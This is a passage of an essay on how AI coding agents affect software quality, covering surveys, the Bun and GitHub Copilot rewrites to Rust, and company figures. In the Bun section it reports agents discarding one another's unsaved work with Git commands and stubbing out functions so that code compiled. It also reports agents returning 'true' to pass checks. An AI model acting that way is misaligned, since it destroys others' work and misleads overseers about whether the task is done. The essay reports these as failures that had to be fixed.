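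The randomised trials showed that people judge their own speed poorly. Defects are even harder to report, since they often appear weeks later and to someone else. In DORA's survey, 59% of respondents said AI had improved their code and 10% said it had made it worse, but heavier use was associated with more failed deployments. Both findings could be accurate if each change looks fine to its author but problems arise when many changes reach testing and release together. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output.

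Researchers have also rarely asked about defects. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use AI coding tools, and only four covered quality assurance. Most of the 35 were short-term and focused on immediate productivity.

METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers how much more valuable the staff's work has become. Managers see the work of several people and some of its consequences, so they may well judge its value better. But a manager who chose the tools has a reason to report that they helped.

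## Case reports of rewrites, failures and AI bug-finding

Studies of many projects show what happens on average, but seldom how a particular fault was missed. A detailed account of one project can show that, but not how common its outcome is, because people choose which projects to write about. If a hundred teams tried to rewrite a large program with AI and ten succeeded, readers would probably hear about most of the ten successes and few of the ninety failures.

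The most detailed accounts from 2026 concern rewrites, in which a team moves a working program into another programming language. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites a 2000 essay in which the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. Rewrites took so long that users waited a year or more for new features, and the new version often did little more than the old one.

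### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, with 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory. If they release it too early, later code may read or overwrite other data, which can crash the program or give an attacker a way in. Bun kept having both problems. The language Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it.

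In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and says his team would never have attempted that. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5, so his employer benefits from a success story. But he also describes the project's mistakes in detail.

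He first spent three hours working out with Claude which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for errors, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

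None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a list of things to fix. They then worked through the failures in Bun's existing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The tests are in TypeScript, so the same ones could check both versions. On one Linux system they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

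### How errors arose and who caught them

Two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing a copy of the code began running Git commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved work. Sumner banned those commands. Later he asked the agents to make the code compile, and some replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

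StrongDM's agents had taken a similar shortcut by writing code that always returned "true". Sumner mostly responded to such faults by changing his agents' instructions and running the agents again, much as a lean car plant looks for the cause of a defect instead of repairing each car at the end of the line.

The reviewing agents found some faults that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection, but before the library did so, Rust automatically freed memory that the library still needed. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

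By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults in things that had worked before) that had got through, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Bun's developers had put a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that the program is in the state its author expects. Zig ran the step in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent removes such checks from the version that users get, so the step disappeared too. The developers' own version worked, but some users' web pages stopped updating properly as they edited them.

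Sumner had asked for a literal translation so that people could compare the two versions line by line. This made most mistakes easier to spot, but probably made faults like the missing step harder to spot. The reviewing agents used the same model as the translators, so they may have misread the Rust in the same way. Stanford Law School's essay on software factories warned of this weakness when agents check other agents' work.

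Another regression came from a placeholder that nobody replaced. A translator used 64 where the Zig code calculated 2,048, and left a comment that a later stage would supply the right value. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

### Whether Bun improved

Sumner reports that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs he could reproduce in the last Zig version. In one test that packaged the same small project 2,000 times, Bun's memory use reached 6,745 megabytes in the old version and 609 in the new one. The new version was also 2% to 5% faster on his benchmarks.

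Prisma, an outside company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found similar improvements. It repeatedly loaded the same stored file and discarded it. The old version exceeded 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. The old version also failed after Prisma paused a program and resumed it. Bun still counted dead database connections as live, so new requests waited forever without an error message. The Rust version recovered in Prisma's tests. Prisma's engineers also found the new code easier to contribute to, which is some evidence of better maintainability. They limited their claims to the failures they had tested and said that people still needed to review the translated code.

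The improvement seems to come mainly from Rust, which any team could have adopted by hand with enough time. AI made the change affordable, as the Bessemer process made steel rails affordable. Some of the gains came from extra work, including better detection of memory leaks.

The 128 fixes and 19 regressions can't be reliably compared, because Sumner's team had years to learn about the old bugs and only eight weeks to learn about the new ones. He also published his count before the first stable release in Rust, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August. Claude Code had been using the Rust version since June, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed, so a disastrous hidden fault is unlikely. Bun 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with fixes for 202 issues, but that number doesn't measure what the rewrite broke, because an issue can be a feature request or a fault that predates the rewrite.

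About 4% of the Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, which allow operations that the compiler can't check. Much of this code connects Bun to C and C++ libraries, and it can still have the memory faults that Rust normally prevents.

### GitHub's gradual rewrite

GitHub used Copilot to rewrite in Rust the software that runs its Copilot agent, including the agent's sessions, tools and calls to models. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The project took about three and a half months and produced over 800,000 lines of Rust. Engineer's Codex reports Toub's figures of about $120,000 spent on AI and three weeks of his own time, compared with the year or two a whole team would have needed without agents.

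Sumner replaced all of Bun at once, while GitHub replaced one component at a time. InfoQ counts 128 pull requests, and GitHub's team published 135 releases during the work. The old and new parts had to run together, which takes extra code to connect them. But users tried each new part soon after the agents wrote it, and a fault that appeared after one replacement was probably in that component.

*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) qualifies GitHub's claim that one engineer and a team of agents did the migration. Toub led it, but colleagues reviewed the work and wrote the code that lets programs in other languages use the new software. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. If all of them arrived in the 128 pull requests, the average request had over 6,000 lines, roughly 120 times the median for people in Kraishan's study. People can review changes that large only selectively,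 so automated tests and comparison with the old program did much of the checking.

In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new software ran 3 to 6 times as fast as the old when it ran as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another program, an option users have to turn on. These are large gains for users, but like Bun's lower memory use, they come partly from the new language.

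### Why rewrites suit agents

Willison quotes a developer who used Claude Code and Codex to move parts of a JavaScript engine, the software that runs JavaScript code, from C++ to Rust. The developer required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output and reported no regressions. All three projects could check their results automatically, much as the armouries checked parts with gauges.

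| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software | Parts of a JavaScript engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript | C++ |
| New Rust code | about 780,000 lines | over 800,000 lines | about 25,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks | about 2 weeks |
| What the agents' work had to match | Existing tests and the Zig code | Automated tests and the old software | The old version's exact output |
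| Method | Whole program at once | One component at a time | Parts chosen and ordered by the developer |

A rewrite can also inherit faults from the old program. The agents copied an old error in Bun's handling of long file names, and the smaller limit then made it easier to trigger. Engineer's Codex adds that agents tend to miss an old program's undocumented behaviour. New products are harder still, because no program can check whether a screen feels right or whether a feature should exist. A faithful rewrite keeps the old design, so these projects provide much more evidence about conformance quality than about design quality.

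The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* names three conditions for repeating Sumner's result: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well the rewrite will work. A firm whose old system has few tests would first have to find out what the system is supposed to do, then write the tests.

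That weakens the case for applying the results to old systems in general. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of one engineer rewriting a million lines in a month. It calls the idea that a few engineers could modernise a system of several million lines within months dangerously naive, and warns that board members in government and finance would love to believe it. Sumner worked faster than the target rate, but on about half a million lines that he had known for years.

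### Company figures on volume and success

AI companies also publish figures about their own programming, but many measure only volume, such as lines of code or pull requests. Those figures don't measure whether the code was good or necessary, and in the GitHub data that Demirer and colleagues studied, lines of code grew far more than releases. A single rewrite can also distort the total. Bun's rewrite added about a million lines of code, though it wasn't meant to give users anything new.

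OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who used Codex to build a new internal codebase. After five months it had about a million lines and some 1,500 merged pull requests. GitHub's rewrite had about as many lines in 128 pull requests. OpenAI's team had nearly twelve times as many because the two teams divided their work differently, so pull request counts are a poor measure of how much work each team did.

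EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

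The difference matters because people have to check the attempts. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking an agent's attempt takes 45 minutes, and a person redoes each failed task from scratch. At a success rate of 79%, the average task takes about 1 hour and 23 minutes of human time. At 25% it takes three hours, so the agent saves no time. In practice a failed attempt may still contain useful code, or it may hide a fault that the check misses.

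OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warns that OpenAI's overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. It also reports that agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures running time, including time agents spend on mistakes, and not discoveries or successful experiments.

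### Maintainers and an autonomous agent

Microsoft published an account of using GitHub's autonomous agent for ten months on the .NET runtime, the core software that runs .NET programs. The project is a demanding test because it has millions of lines of code and strict reviewers. But Microsoft owns GitHub, so it had an interest in the result.

According to the summary on daily.dev, the agent submitted 878 pull requests and the maintainers merged 535. The summary gives a success rate of 67.9%, which presumably excludes requests that were still open, since 535 is only 61% of 878. The success rate was highest for cleaning up and removing code (84.7%) and lowest for making code faster (54.5%). The agent was good at well-defined, mechanical jobs but struggled with decisions about how the software should fit together.

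Instructions for setting up the project raised the success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, though better models over the same period may account for some of the increase. The effect is larger than the uncertain benefit of instruction files in public projects, but it is plausible because an agent has to be able to build a project to test its own changes.

The team found that review had replaced writing code as the bottleneck, as Chen and Stratton found in firms. Tests made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added, but the maintainers warned that such tests can record wrong behaviour as correct. Suppose a function should give a 10% discount on orders of $100 or more but gives it only above $100. An agent that writes a test by reading the function may check that a $100 order gets no discount. That test will pass until someone corrects the function. Bun's developers had written their tests before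 the rewrite, so they couldn't have based them on the new code.

### Agents as inspectors

Agents that produce faulty code can also look for faults. After Sumner merged the Rust version, his team ran 11 rounds of security review with Claude and dealt with the findings. It also began continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to another program to see what breaks. By July, the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers, which read files such as JavaScript and CSS, 100 billion times. When it finds a fault, Claude reproduces it and proposes a fix, and a person reviews the change. This process had led to about 15 pull requests.

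A fault found by a fuzzer is easy to verify because it comes with an input that triggers it, so anyone can run the program again and see the failure. When a reviewing agent reports that some code could fail, someone first has to work out whether the report is right. A maintainer who receives many such reports can easily spend more time on the wrong ones than on repairing the real faults.

Sumner reduced that burden by having agents act on the objections and then running the compiler and tests on the result. He doesn't report how many objections were mistaken. He also had a large budget and an unreleased model, which let him have two agents review every file, and he spent much of the 11 days watching the agents.
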